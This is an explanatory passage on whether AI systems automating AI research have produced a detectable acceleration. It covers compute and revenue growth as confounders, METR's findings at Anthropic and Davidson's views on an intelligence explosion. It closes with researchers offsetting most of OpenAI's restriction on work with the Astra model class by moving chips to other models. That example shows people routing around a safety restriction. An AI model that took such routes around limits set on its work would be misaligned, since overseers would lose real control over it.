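Feedback is hard to detect in these data mainly because spending and computing power also grew exponentially. Suppose the Epoch index rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used to train a model. If that computing power grows by the same percentage every year, the index rises by the same number of points every year, even if machines do none of the research. The steady rise since 2024 could therefore have happened without feedback.

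Faster progress doesn't prove feedback either, because AI companies' revenue has also grown faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Those rates equal 1.7, 2.2 and 3 doublings a year. If research spending had grown at the same rate as revenue, and the index had risen with the logarithm of spending, progress would have been about 1.8 times as fast in 2026 as in 2024, which is almost the same as METR's figure for Anthropic.

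Total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if each company's growth rate stays the same. Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, so does the growth rate of the total. A sum of two exponentials with different growth rates always has a shrinking doubling time until the faster one dominates, and during that period it resembles growth toward a singularity.

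Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that Anthropic's training computation had not started to grow faster. These findings may not conflict, since spending also covers staff, data and experiments.

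The timing suggests that AI was not the only cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's progress sped up from October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1 per cent of the research in February 2026. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. One candidate is the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. It began as a small part of training, so developers could increase it faster than their total computing power. This effect ends once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total.

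In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what the findings at Anthropic mean for the feedback loop, and thinks they show that more capable AI adds more research labour than he had expected. Because that labour sped up progress while computing power grew at the same rate as before, he also rejects the view that a shortage of experiments makes extra labour nearly useless. He still considers such a shortage plausible later. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1/2, unlimited labour could at most double effective research, so a twofold speed-up is possible even with a severe bottleneck ahead.

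Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion depends on whether progress would keep accelerating if computing power stopped growing, which nobody has tested. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind several times as more data arrived.

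Spending is also part of a feedback loop, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and research. To distinguish this slower loop from the software loop, researchers would need records of software progress, staff and computing power from the same company over several years.

OpenAI's safety restrictions in August 2026 show how hard it would be to hold computing power fixed, even temporarily. In the week after the company restricted work on Astra, the chips allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the fall by moving capacity to other models.
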